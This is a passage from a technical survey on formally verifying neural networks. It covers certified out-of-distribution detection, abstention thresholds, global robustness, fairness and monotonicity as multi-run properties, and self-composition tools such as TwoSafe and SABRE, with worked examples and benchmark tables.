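For house numbers, the guaranteed AUC is almost as high as the ordinary AUC, and the network is no less accurate than one with normal training. The guarantees are weakest where the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. The digit classifier averaged 27.1% confidence on handwritten letters, compared with 91.5% after normal training, but its guaranteed AUC was close to zero. The strongest attacks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried reduced the AUC only to 53.8%, so the low guarantee doesn't show that attacks would succeed that often. Some of the difference may come from loose bounds.

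Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, criticised the earlier method for being hard to train and for requiring fairly shallow networks, which limits accuracy. They keep an ordinary classifier and add a second, smaller task for a separate network, which estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is familiar. With $K$ classes, the combined output for class $y$ is

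$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\, p_{\text{cls}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

where $p_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's own softmax value. Since $p_{\text{cls}}$ is never more than 1, the confidence is at most

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\, q(x) + \frac{1}{K}$$

A verifier therefore only needs an upper bound on $q$ and can ignore the classifier. With ten classes and $q \leq 0.1$ throughout a box, the confidence there is at most 0.19. Meinke and colleagues also force all weights in the last layer of the second network to be negative. These weights multiply ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so large outputs can only lower $q$. This prevents the combined confidence from tending to 1 far from the data.

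However, the formula also limits the confidence on familiar inputs. If $q$ is 0.5 for an ordinary photograph, the combined confidence can't exceed 0.55, however certain the classifier is. Meinke and colleagues found that training tends to make $q$ quite low, so after training they add a constant that multiplies the odds of "familiar" by a fixed factor. A larger constant restores confidence on familiar images but weakens the guarantee on unfamiliar ones. They choose the constant by hand because training would otherwise keep increasing it until the guarantees disappeared.

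As with local robustness, each certificate applies only to the box around one image. Good results on data sets the network never saw in training suggest that similar images would also receive low limits, but don't prove it.

### Abstaining below the threshold

A system can check whether its confidence is at least $\kappa$ each time it runs, instead of relying on a proof that it always is. If the confidence is high enough, the system returns the predicted class. Otherwise it abstains and hands the input to a person or switches to a safe fallback.

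This rule guarantees, without any verification, that every answer the system gives on any input has a confidence of at least $\kappa$. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because the system abstains on part of any path from class A to class B.

A proof of minimum confidence on $X$ shows that such a system never abstains on $X$. This could matter if abstaining is disruptive, as when a vehicle has to stop. Without such a proof, the rule may be safe but make the system abstain so often that it is nearly useless. If the inputs of the example network are spread evenly over the square, the system abstains on 53% of them for $\kappa = 0.6$ and on 74% for $\kappa = 0.65$. For $\kappa = 0.75$ it never answers, because the network's confidence on the square is at most 0.73.

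The rule doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct. If the network is perfectly calibrated, at least a share $\kappa$ of the accepted answers will be right on average, but only for the kind of input on which it is calibrated. Hein and colleagues set the threshold so that the CIFAR-10 network would accept 95% of its own test images, then measured how many inputs of other kinds it accepted.

| Inputs | Accepted after ordinary training | Accepted after ACET |
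|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise the confidence | 100% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial examples made from test images | 100% | 59.0% |

After ordinary training, the rule accepts most of the inputs it should refuse. ACET helps a lot with noise and house numbers but hardly at all with unfamiliar photographs. A certified upper limit on confidence guarantees some of these refusals. If the limit $u$ for a box is below $\kappa$, the system abstains on every input in that box. For the chimpanzee, any threshold of 0.227 or more is enough.

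Abstention also affects which errors a verifier needs to look for. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues argued that when people inspect low-confidence predictions or postpone the decision, a change of class matters only if the network is confident both before and after the change. Checking for such changes requires comparing two runs of the network.

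## Properties that compare two runs, 2017 to 2023

A bank might require two things of a network that screens loan applications: it must never grant a loan to an applicant with no income, and if it grants someone a loan, it must also grant one to an otherwise identical applicant who earns more. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, use rules like these to contrast ordinary safety with 2-safety. A single approved application from someone without income refutes the first rule. Refuting the second takes two applications, because refusing an applicant is acceptable as long as the network also refuses every otherwise identical applicant who earns less.

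Suppose the example network is the lender, where $x_1$ is income on a scale from 0 to 1, $x_2$ is gender, coded as 0 or 1, and class A means that the bank grants the loan, with ties counting as refusals. An applicant with no income has a logit A of $x_2$, which never exceeds 1, so the network satisfies the first rule. It also satisfies the second, because logit A never falls when $x_1$ rises. But it is not fair, because at an income of 0.3 it refuses applicants whose gender is coded 0 (logit A is 0.6) and accepts those coded 1 (logit A is 1.3).

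### Four requirements on pairs of inputs

*Global robustness* has no fixed reference input, so both inputs vary:

$$\text{for all } x, x': \; \|x - x'\| \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(x'))$$

If $x_2$ can again be any number between 0 and 1, the inputs $(0.51, 0.3)$ and $(0.49, 0.3)$ are a counterexample to this for a radius of 0.02. Logit A is 1.02 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so the network puts them in different classes.

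*Lipschitz continuity* limits how fast an output can change. For output $i$ and a constant $K$, it requires

$$\text{for all } x, x': \; |f(x)_i - f(x')_i| \leq K \, \|x - x'\|$$

The inputs $(0.9, 0.5)$ and $(0.8, 0.5)$ are 0.1 apart and their values of logit A differ by 0.2, so the network violates the requirement for $K = 1.5$. It satisfies the requirement for $K = 2$ because neither $2x_1$ nor $x_1 + x_2$ can change by more than twice the largest change in an input.

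*Monotonicity* in input $j$ requires that raising this input alone never lowers the output:

$$\text{for all } x, x': \; x_j \leq x'_j \text{ and } x_i = x'_i \text{ for } i \neq j \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \leq f(x')$$

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, wanted monotonicity from a classifier that detects web pages that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often run many background threads, so more threads should never make a page look less suspicious. In their worked example, the verifier finds two pages that differ only in their number of threads, and the classifier scores the page with three threads as less suspicious than the page with one. If the classifier is monotonic, an attacker who can only add things to a page can't lower its score. Chen and colleagues' classifiers are sums of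 logical rules instead of neural networks, but the definitions are the same.

*Individual fairness* requires similar treatment for similar people. Split each input into a sensitive attribute $s$ and the remaining attributes $n$. The version that Athavale and colleagues gave in 2024 is

$$\text{for all } (s,n), (s',n'): \; s \neq s' \text{ and } \|n - n'\| \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(f(s,n)) = \text{class}(f(s',n'))$$

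The two applicants with an income of 0.3 are a counterexample to it even for $\varepsilon = 0$. Boetius and Leue use the case $\varepsilon = 0$ as an example but consider it too simple a criterion of fairness. A network that never receives the sensitive attribute meets this criterion automatically, but may still discriminate through correlated attributes, such as an address.

Seshia and colleagues also describe demographic parity, a kind of fairness that requires the probability of each decision to be the same for every value of the sensitive attribute. Comparing two applicants cannot show a violation, because the property concerns rates across a population.

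### What a single run can't reveal

The union test proves that global robustness is not a single-run property. The proof is simplest for a version that limits the change in the output: if two inputs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, their outputs differ by at most $\delta$. Take three networks with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the same two hidden neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Only their output weights differ:

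$$f_1(x) = -\text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad f_2(x) = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad f_3(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

When $x \leq 0$, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(x)$ outputs 0, so $f_3$ has the same run as $f_1$, including the hidden values. When $x \geq 0$, it has the same run as $f_2$. Every run of $f_3$ is therefore a run of $f_1$ or $f_2$. The outputs of $f_1$ stay between −1 and 0 and those of $f_2$ between 0 and 1, so both networks satisfy the requirement for $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and $\delta = 1$. But $f_3$ violates it, because its output changes by 1.5 between $x = -0.75$ and $x = 0.75$. The same construction works for small radii, with a few more neurons to make the slope steeper and shorter.

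The version that compares classes needs a different argument when inputs vary continuously. The argument used for local robustness with the class left open works here too. Any run of any network is also a run of some constant network, and constant networks are globally robust, Lipschitz continuous for every $K$, monotone and fair. A set of allowed runs for any of these properties would therefore have to contain every run, so none of them is a single-run property.

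A monitor therefore cannot detect a violation from one run, even with access to the hidden values. It can check a confidence threshold on each input as it arrives, but to detect unfair treatment it has to compare applicants with each other. Two applicants who differ only in gender may never apply, so the monitor may have to construct the second applicant and run the network again.

### Testing pairs without labels

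In *metamorphic testing*, the tester creates a second input by changing the first in a way that determines how the two outputs should be related, then checks whether they are. The tester often doesn't need to know the right answer for either input. Christakis and colleagues built a language called Nomos for writing such requirements and a tool that generates the tests. One of their requirements is that a person's predicted risk of reoffending should not fall if they have committed more felonies. Another is that adding complaints to a hotel review should not make it look more positive. A third, which does use labels, is that a network that recognises a blurred digit correctly should also recognise the sharp original.

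They ran 5,000 tests per requirement and repeated this ten times with different random choices. The last column gives the average number of distinct violations, summed over each model's requirements.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Requirements | Violated | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Neural network | 74% | 12 | 7 | 960 |
| Risk of reoffending | Decision tree | 72% | 12 | 6 | 295 |
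| Credit decisions | Neural network | 78% | 10 | 6 | 295 |
| Credit decisions | Decision tree | 70% | 10 | 6 | 287 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 97% | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| Spoken commands | Neural network | 84% | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Hotel reviews | Neural network | 82% | 4 | 4 | 3,288 |
| Moon-landing game | Learned controller | – | 2 | 2 | 3,459 |

Of the 30 requirements, 24 were violated by at least one model. For four of the other six, the models almost never used the feature in question, so they satisfied the requirement trivially. Violations were usually easy to find, but one requirement on the reoffending network averaged only 0.5 violations per round, or five in 50,000 tests, so at least half of the rounds found none. Tests like these can show that a model violates a requirement, but they can't prove that the requirement holds for the pairs they didn't test.

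The requirements for the moon-landing game compare more than two runs. Lowering the ground gives the lander more time, so the controller shouldn't win less often. The game involves chance, so the tester plays ten games on the original ground and ten on the lowered ground, with matching random numbers, and compares the wins. Christakis and colleagues classify this as a 20-safety property.

They also used the violations for training, by starting some practice games from positions where the controller had broken a requirement. They trained ten controllers this way and ten in the usual way, and picked the version with the fewest violations from each training run. The controllers averaged 10.9 violations with the new method and 16.7 without it. This is a small study of one game, and all twenty controllers had violations.

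### Why plain global robustness allows only one class

Local robustness fails at inputs close to a decision boundary. Global robustness requires local robustness at every input, so one such failure rules it out. In the example network, with $x_2 = 0.3$, the boundary is at $x_1 = 0.5$. For any small radius $\varepsilon$, the inputs $(0.5 + \varepsilon/2,\; 0.3)$ and $(0.5 - \varepsilon/2,\; 0.3)$ are $\varepsilon$ apart, and their A logits are $1 + \varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$. The network gives them different classes, so it isn't globally robust for any positive radius.

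Retraining can't fix this. Suppose a network is globally robust on the square with a radius of 0.1 and assigns class A to $(0.95, 0.3)$. Then it must also assign class A to $(0.85, 0.3)$, then to $(0.75, 0.3)$, and after nine steps to $(0.05, 0.3)$. Steps of this size connect any two inputs in the square, so the network must assign class A to the whole square. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, conclude that a classifier with more than one class can satisfy the plain definition only for trivial changes to the input.

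A confidence threshold above ½ also forces a single class on a connected set, but that proof requires the network to be continuous. The proof for local robustness only requires that any two inputs be connected by a chain of steps, each at most $\varepsilon$ long, so it applies to digital images if $\varepsilon$ is at least one brightness level.

The fairness definition also forces the network to give every applicant the same decision if $\varepsilon$ is positive and the other attributes vary continuously. Two applicants of the same gender with slightly different incomes must both get the same decision as an applicant of the other gender, and therefore the same decision as each other. Repeating this step links applicants with very different incomes. With $\varepsilon = 0$ there is no such chain, because the definition compares only applicants whose other attributes are identical. Monotonicity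 doesn't force a constant decision either, because it forbids changes in only one direction.

### Weaker definitions that networks can meet

Limiting the change in the output, as in the union-test proof, avoids the collapse. Boetius and Leue trace this version to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues, written before verifiers could handle it. The example network satisfies it with $\delta = 2\varepsilon$. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that people want a classifier's answer to stay the same, rather than its output to change only slightly. Logit A changes by only 0.04 between $(0.51, 0.3)$ and $(0.49, 0.3)$, but the applicant loses the loan.

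Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the network decline to answer. They add a class for "uncertain", written $\bot$, and require only that two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other never get two different ordinary classes. To build such a network, they compute a Lipschitz constant $K_i$ for each logit and add one more logit. If $j$ is the leading class and $r$ is a radius, the extra logit is

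$$z_\bot = \max_{i \neq j} \big( z_i + (K_i + K_j)\, r \big)$$

The margin between class $j$ and class $i$ can shrink by at most $(K_i + K_j)\,r$ within distance $r$. If $z_j$ is larger than $z_\bot$, class $j$ keeps the highest score within that distance, so the original network is locally robust at this input. Two inputs that get different ordinary classes must be more than $2r$ apart, since otherwise their midpoint would have both classes. Choosing $r = \varepsilon/2$ therefore guarantees global robustness with radius $\varepsilon$.

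On the example network, $K_A = 2$ and $K_B = 0$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the network gives no answer when logit A is between 0.9 and 1.1, which happens on 14.5% of the square. Checking whether it can answer on an input takes only one run, because the constants already contain the necessary information about all other inputs.

Leino and colleagues bound these constants by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. On the example network this gives $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 = 2$ for logit A, which is exact. On ordinary networks, such global bounds have usually been far too large to be useful, so they include the extra logit during training, which helps keep the constants small. A network that answers "uncertain" everywhere would also be globally robust, so the guarantee has to be judged together with accuracy. With a Euclidean radius of 1.58, the network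 gave the correct class rather than "uncertain" for 63% of test images of handwritten digits.

Athavale and colleagues describe two fairness methods that divide the inputs by categorical features and compare only pairs in the same part. Within each part, a change of class still counts as a violation, so a network that uses a continuous feature such as income to separate two classes there violates the property. The methods also miss violations between inputs in different parts, because they never compare those inputs.

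The remaining option is to require robustness only where the network is confident. In the version by Chen and colleagues, if the classifier rates something as malicious with a confidence of at least, say, 0.98, an attacker must not be able to make it look benign by changing features that are easy to change. These features may still decide the classification in doubtful cases. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier of Twitter spam accounts that satisfies five global properties, including this one. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower than that of a standard model without guarantees, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher.

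Athavale and colleagues adopted the idea for neural networks in 2024:

$$\text{for all } x, x': \; \|x - x'\| \leq \varepsilon \text{ and } \text{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(x'))$$

On the example network with a radius of 0.1, logit A can change by at most 0.2, so the class can change only if the gap between the logits is at most 0.2. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of 0.55, so the network satisfies the definition for $\kappa = 0.55$. It does not satisfy the definition for $\kappa = 0.52$, because the inputs $(0.55, 0.3)$ and $(0.46, 0.3)$ are 0.09 apart, and the network puts the first in class A with a confidence of 0.525 and the second in class B.

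*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also evaluates a symmetric version, in which a change of class counts only if the network is confident on both inputs. This version is the same as Leino and colleagues' requirement if "uncertain" means a confidence of at most $\kappa$. With it, a threshold of 0.525 is enough for the example network.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin between the two highest logits instead of softmax confidence and look for the smallest margin that guarantees robustness. For the example network and a radius of 0.1, any margin above 0.2 is enough. Their definition can also allow some changes of class but not others. For example, a perturbed image of a dog may be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

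Both kinds of threshold depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the example network's logits by 5 does not change any predicted class, but it raises the necessary margin from 0.2 to 1 and the necessary confidence from 0.55 to 0.73. Two networks with different thresholds may therefore be equally robust.

### Robust at every test point

Verifying local robustness at every test point doesn't establish global robustness, because it leaves out pairs of inputs that lie between the test points. Suppose the test set for the example network consists of $(0.9, 0.5)$, $(0.7, 0.2)$, $(0.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.1, 0.6)$. The network is locally robust at all four with a radius of 0.1. The class changes between $(0.51, 0.3)$ and $(0.49, 0.3)$, but none of the four boxes contains either point.

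The network's confidence at those two inputs is only about 0.5. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves every predicted class the same, so the network is still locally robust at the four test points. But it now predicts class A at $(0.51, 0.3)$ and class B at $(0.49, 0.3)$, each with a confidence of 0.88. The four proofs are valid for both networks, although the scaled one switches from one confident prediction to the opposite within a distance of 0.02.

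Certified accuracy is a reliable estimate only for inputs that resemble the test set, and Chen and colleagues point out that new inputs in security often don't. Malware changes over time, and attackers can choose samples unlike those in the test set.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's experiments give an idea of how much a data set can miss. Any violation at a given margin shows that global robustness requires a larger margin. They compared the largest margins at which they could establish a violation using images in a data set with those from their search over all possible images. The margins from the search were 9.2 times as large. This probably overstates the practical risk, because most possible images are meaningless noise. Their definition deliberately covers every possible input. They note that it could in theory be restricted to meaningful images, but that there is generally no formal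 way to describe them.

### Requirements that no fixed number of runs can refute

Global robustness, Lipschitz continuity, monotonicity and individual fairness all forbid certain pairs of runs, so one forbidden pair is enough to refute them. Other requirements demand that a suitable second run exists. A bank might want every refused applicant to be able to get the loan by raising their income by at most 0.2:

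$$\text{for all } x \text{ in class B, there exists } x' \text{ in class A with } x_1 \leq x'_1 \leq x_1 + 0.2 \text{ and } x'_2 = x_2$$

The example network fails this requirement for an applicant with an income of 0.1 and $x_2 = 0$, since even the highest permitted income, 0.3, gives a logit A of only 0.6. No finite number of failed runs refutes the requirement by itself, because refuting it takes an argument about all the permitted incomes. Here the logit is monotonic in income, so no lower permitted income is enough either.

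Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, study requirements of this form for programs that make random choices. In one of their examples, the output can be any number at least as large as a public input, whatever the secret input is, so an observer learns nothing about the secret. But two runs with the same public input can have different outputs, which violates simple non-interference. The appropriate requirement is that for any two runs, a third exists with the public input and output of the first and the secret input of the second. They note that this requirement is not $k$-safety for any $k$.

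Beutner and Finkbeiner treat such a requirement as a game, because joining copies of the program into one doesn't reduce it to ordinary safety. An opponent builds the given runs step by step, and the verifier responds by building the run that has to exist. The requirement holds if the verifier has a winning strategy. For a deterministic network, this form of non-interference is equivalent to the simple one, because the inputs of the third run determine its output. The bank's rule doesn't simplify like this, because many incomes could serve as $x'_1$.

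## Checking two runs as one, 2023 to 2026

Global robustness, monotonicity and individual fairness are not single-run properties of a network. But each becomes a single-run property of a larger network made of two copies of the original, and ordinary verifiers can then check it. This technique is called *self-composition*. Barthe and colleagues introduced it for programs in 2004, in their work on secure information flow. For a feed-forward network it takes three steps:

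1. Copy the network, with all its weights. The two copies have no connections between them, so the joined network takes two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and computes $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ side by side.
2. Join the inputs by allowing only the pairs that the property compares. For global robustness, these are the pairs with $\|x - x'\| \leq \varepsilon$.
3. State the relation between the two outputs as a requirement on the output of the joined network, for example that both halves choose the same class.

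For the example network, the joined network has four inputs, four hidden neurons and four logits. On the input $(0.51, 0.3, 0.49, 0.3)$, the hidden neurons output 0.81, 0.21, 0.79 and 0.19. The logits are $(1.02, 1)$ in the first half and $(0.98, 1)$ in the second, so the first half chooses A and the second chooses B. This single run of the joined network refutes global robustness for a radius of 0.02.

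The second step causes a practical difficulty. Many verifiers expect the inputs to form a box, in which each varies independently, but here $x'$ has to stay close to $x$. In 2023 Boetius and Leue dealt with this by adding auxiliary networks before and after the copies. The first one generates the pair. For a radius of 0.1 on the example network, it can take $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and two shifts $t_1$ and $t_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and compute

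$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i + t_i) - \text{ReLU}(x_i + t_i - 1)$$

This is $x_i + t_i$, cut off at 0 and 1. As the four numbers range over their box, the auxiliary network produces every permitted pair and no others. The second auxiliary network turns the relation into one number that is negative exactly when the pair violates it. To require that logit A change by at most 0.2, for instance, it can compute

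$$0.2 - \text{ReLU}(z_A - z'_A) - \text{ReLU}(z'_A - z_A)$$

The whole question is now whether a network's output can be negative for some input in a box, which is a standard query.

Joining the copies by hand was also a way around a limit of VNN-LIB, the language used for queries in the verification competition. In its first version, a query can refer only to the inputs and outputs of one network on one run. It can require one logit to exceed another, but it can't refer to the same logit on a second run. Users therefore had to build the joined network themselves and submit it as an ordinary one. Version 2.0, from May 2026, lets users declare several networks in a query, each with its own inputs and outputs, and state that two of them are the same. Tools can then join the copies themselves or choose a method that uses the fact that they are identical.

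### Only the confident inputs

Athavale and colleagues applied self-composition in 2024 to the confidence-based version of global robustness, in which an input with confidence above $\kappa$ must have the same class as every input within $\varepsilon$ of it. On the joined network, a counterexample is an input for which

$$\|x - x'\| \leq \varepsilon, \qquad \text{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa, \qquad \text{class}(f(x)) \neq \text{class}(f(x'))$$

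Their verifier, Marabou, has no operation for "the class" or "not equal". They therefore check separately, for each class $i$, whether $i$ can have the highest score in the first copy, with enough confidence, but not in the second.

On the example network with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smallest threshold that works is about 0.55, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 between the logits. A threshold of 0.54 is too low because the network outputs A with a confidence of 0.545 at $(0.59, 0.3)$ but outputs B at $(0.495, 0.3)$.

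A verifier finds this threshold only if it tracks how the two copies are related. Bounding every neuron separately puts logit A between 0 and 3 in both copies, so the bounds allow it to be 3 in one and 0 in the other. With these bounds, the verifier can prove the property only for thresholds of 0.88 or more, the confidence that corresponds to a logit A of 3. The network's confidence on the square never exceeds 0.73, so these proofs don't cover any actual input.

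Athavale and colleagues ran their experiments on four public data sets about people. German Credit labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The other three are used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), will reoffend (COMPAS) or will pass the bar exam (Law School). On each data set they trained a fully connected ReLU network with up to 50 neurons. The accuracies were 71%, 77%, 74% and 94%, in that order, and adding neurons or layers did not improve them.

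For German Credit, Marabou found counterexamples to robustness for thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. A binary search found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds. The other three networks were robust for thresholds above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less.

Thresholds so close to 0.5 are surprisingly low. The Adult and Law School networks have two classes, so their confidence is above 0.5 on every input that isn't a tie. With such a low threshold, as a continuous input varies, either the predicted class never changes within a connected set of inputs, or the confidence is close to 0.5 everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary where it changes. The two networks may predict the same class for almost everyone, which their accuracies don't rule out.

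The fairness queries asked whether the answer can change when only a sensitive attribute does.

| Network | Attribute | Threshold | Marabou's answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 s |
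| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 min |

The German Credit results are strong because a threshold of 0.5 exempts only ties and near ties. For nearly all applicants, changing only the gender or only the age never changes this network's decision.

The COMPAS counterexample at 0.99 is spurious. With the network's three outputs, the softmax approximation can be off by about 0.17. To certify a threshold of 0.999, the tool must rule out violations down to an approximate confidence of 0.828, and a pair it finds may have a real confidence anywhere between the two. When Athavale and colleagues ran the network on the pair Marabou had returned, the real confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair for every threshold below 0.969 and fair from 0.999 upwards, while the range between them is undecided.

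COMPAS also illustrates that a network can be robust without being fair. The same network counts as robust for thresholds above 0.5, yet it can be 96.9% confident in an answer that changes with the person's ethnicity. The definition sets the distance between two different categories to 1, so a robustness check with a smaller tolerance never compares people of different ethnicities.

### Proofs about inputs that don't exist

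If no input reaches the threshold, the confidence-based property holds automatically, and a proof of it is called *vacuous*. The example network satisfies the property for any radius when $\kappa = 0.74$, because its confidence never exceeds 0.73.

In 2024 Athavale and colleagues acknowledged that networks with low confidence can pass in this way. They argued that an accurate network with low confidence is poorly calibrated and therefore undesirable, and they left calibration to other research. That argument doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular proof is vacuous.

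The German Credit result may be an example of a vacuous proof. Athavale and colleagues tested radii from 0.001 to 1.0 and state that at a confidence of 0.75 the network is robust "for all input distances". If this is literally true, it holds even for a radius so large that any two inputs count as close. A single input with confidence above 0.75 would then mean that all other inputs had to be assigned the same class. But the network uses both classes, since there are counterexamples at lower thresholds. So no input could have a confidence above 0.75, and the proof would be vacuous. Whether this applies to the radii they tested depends on the scale of the inputs. If every input feature has a range of at most 1, any two inputs already count as close at a radius of 1.0.

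The verifier can rule this out by searching separately for one input with confidence above $\kappa$. This search concerns a single run and needs only the original network. If the verifier finds such an input, running the network on it confirms the answer.

### Following the difference through the network

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a tool called TwoSafe, which keeps the two copies. As it computes bounds for each copy, layer by layer, it also bounds the difference between them.

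The benefit of calculating the difference directly is easiest to see when both copies of the example network receive the same input. Each copy's zonotope for the second hidden neuron has its own error term, $0.5e_3$ in one and $0.5e'_3$ in the other. Subtracting one zonotope from the other leaves $0.5e_3 - 0.5e'_3$, which can be anything from −1 to 1, although the true difference is 0. When the difference is calculated directly, it starts at 0 in the input layer and stays at 0, because a ReLU gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

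An earlier tool, VeryDiff, used this idea to compare two different networks on the same input. TwoSafe compares one network with itself on different inputs, and the hard part is describing the pairs of inputs. Athavale and colleagues show how the obvious descriptions fail for an input between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1. If both copies use the same term, $0.5 + 0.5e$, their difference is 0, and the analysis can miss every pair whose members differ. If each copy has its own term, the difference can be as large as 1, which exceeds the radius. If the second copy gets the first copy's term plus an extra $0.1h$, its values can range from −0.1 to 1.1, beyond the permitted 0 to 1.

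Their solution is to share most of the range and give each copy a small term of its own:

$$x_1 = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05h, \qquad x'_1 = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05h'$$

Here $e$, $h$ and $h'$ range over $[-1, 1]$. Both values stay between 0 and 1, and their difference is $0.05h - 0.05h'$, which never exceeds 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that the formulas also produce every pair that meets these two conditions. They call the construction a differential halo zonotope because the small terms surround each shared point with a halo of nearby inputs.

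When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of $e$. The half with $e \leq 0$ covers inputs from 0 to 0.55, and the other half covers inputs from 0.45 to 1. The two input ranges overlap by exactly the radius, so every permitted pair lies in at least one of them. Cutting the range of $x_1$ at 0.5 would lose pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, which lie on opposite sides of the cut.

For each ordered pair of different classes, TwoSafe uses a linear-programming solver to check whether one class can lead at the output of the first copy while the other leads at the output of the second. To approximate the softmax condition, it requires the leading logit to exceed every other logit by at least $\ln(\kappa/(1-\kappa))$, the minimum margin for a confidence of $\kappa$. With more than two classes, some inputs meet this condition without reaching confidence $\kappa$, so the tool checks slightly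 more inputs than necessary, but its proofs remain sound.

TwoSafe can require confidence on one input of the pair (the asymmetric property from 2024) or on both (the symmetric property).

Athavale and colleagues compared TwoSafe with the 2024 tool on four networks. The smallest is a version of the Law School network. The others are LHC, which classifies particles at CERN; an ACAS Xu network; and HAR, which recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor values. Each query had a two-hour limit. The table shows how long each proof took, or why there was no proof.

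| Network | ReLUs | ε | κ | TwoSafe, asymmetric | TwoSafe, symmetric | 2024 tool, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| LHC | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | 58 s | False alarm |
| LHC | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s | False alarm |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | 115 min | Timeout |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 112 min | 106 min | Timeout |
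| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s | Timeout |
| HAR | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s | Out of memory |
| HAR | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Refuted, 11 s | Out of memory |
| HAR | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | 11 s | Out of memory |

The two tools are about equally fast on the tiny Law School network, but the 2024 tool proved nothing on the others. Its false alarms on LHC come from its approximation of softmax, which is coarse for a network with five classes.

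A higher threshold usually makes the proof easier because fewer inputs reach it. On ACAS Xu, the symmetric proof took 168,798 splits for a threshold of 0.6 and 2,838 for 0.99. The refuted HAR query also shows that the asymmetric property in the neighbouring table entry is false, even though the tool ran out of memory while checking it. A pair of confident inputs with different classes violates both properties.

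Size alone doesn't explain which networks were hard to verify. HAR has the most neurons and by far the most inputs, but TwoSafe needed no splits for any of its proofs there. HAR's training penalised large weights, which makes verification easier. ACAS Xu has fewer neurons but six layers, so errors in the bounds can grow more.

The ACAS Xu results are also the weakest guarantees. The proofs cover only the inputs of the first property that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017, where the intruder is far away and much slower. The ACAS Xu network is the only one for which TwoSafe found no input that reaches the threshold. It checks only the centres of its zonotopes, so such an input may still exist, but if none does, the proofs are vacuous.

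The 2026 paper states that the earlier work reached only 15 ReLU neurons, whereas the 2024 paper describes networks with "up to 50 neurons". The figures may be compatible, because the larger one could include input and output neurons, but the 2024 paper doesn't list the layer sizes. HAR is 33 times larger than the earlier tool's largest network if that network had 15 neurons, and ten times larger if it had 50, so the 2026 abstract's claim of an order-of-magnitude increase holds either way.

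### Splitting on the difference

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tracks the difference between the copies. *Branch and bound* means repeatedly computing bounds and splitting wherever they are too loose. Verifiers for single runs usually split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. The paper's tool, SABRE, instead splits on which of the two copies has the larger input to a given neuron.

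The example network illustrates the effect. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences between the two inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The first hidden neuron is always active, so its outputs differ by $d_1 + d_2$. The numbers entering the second neuron differ by $d_1 - d_2$, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The basic linear bound on a ReLU's output difference, which SABRE takes from earlier work, says that the second neuron's outputs differ by at most $0.5(d_1 - d_2) + 0.1$. Adding the two neurons gives

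$$z_A - z'_A \;\leq\; 1.5d_1 + 0.5d_2 + 0.1 \;\leq\; 0.3$$

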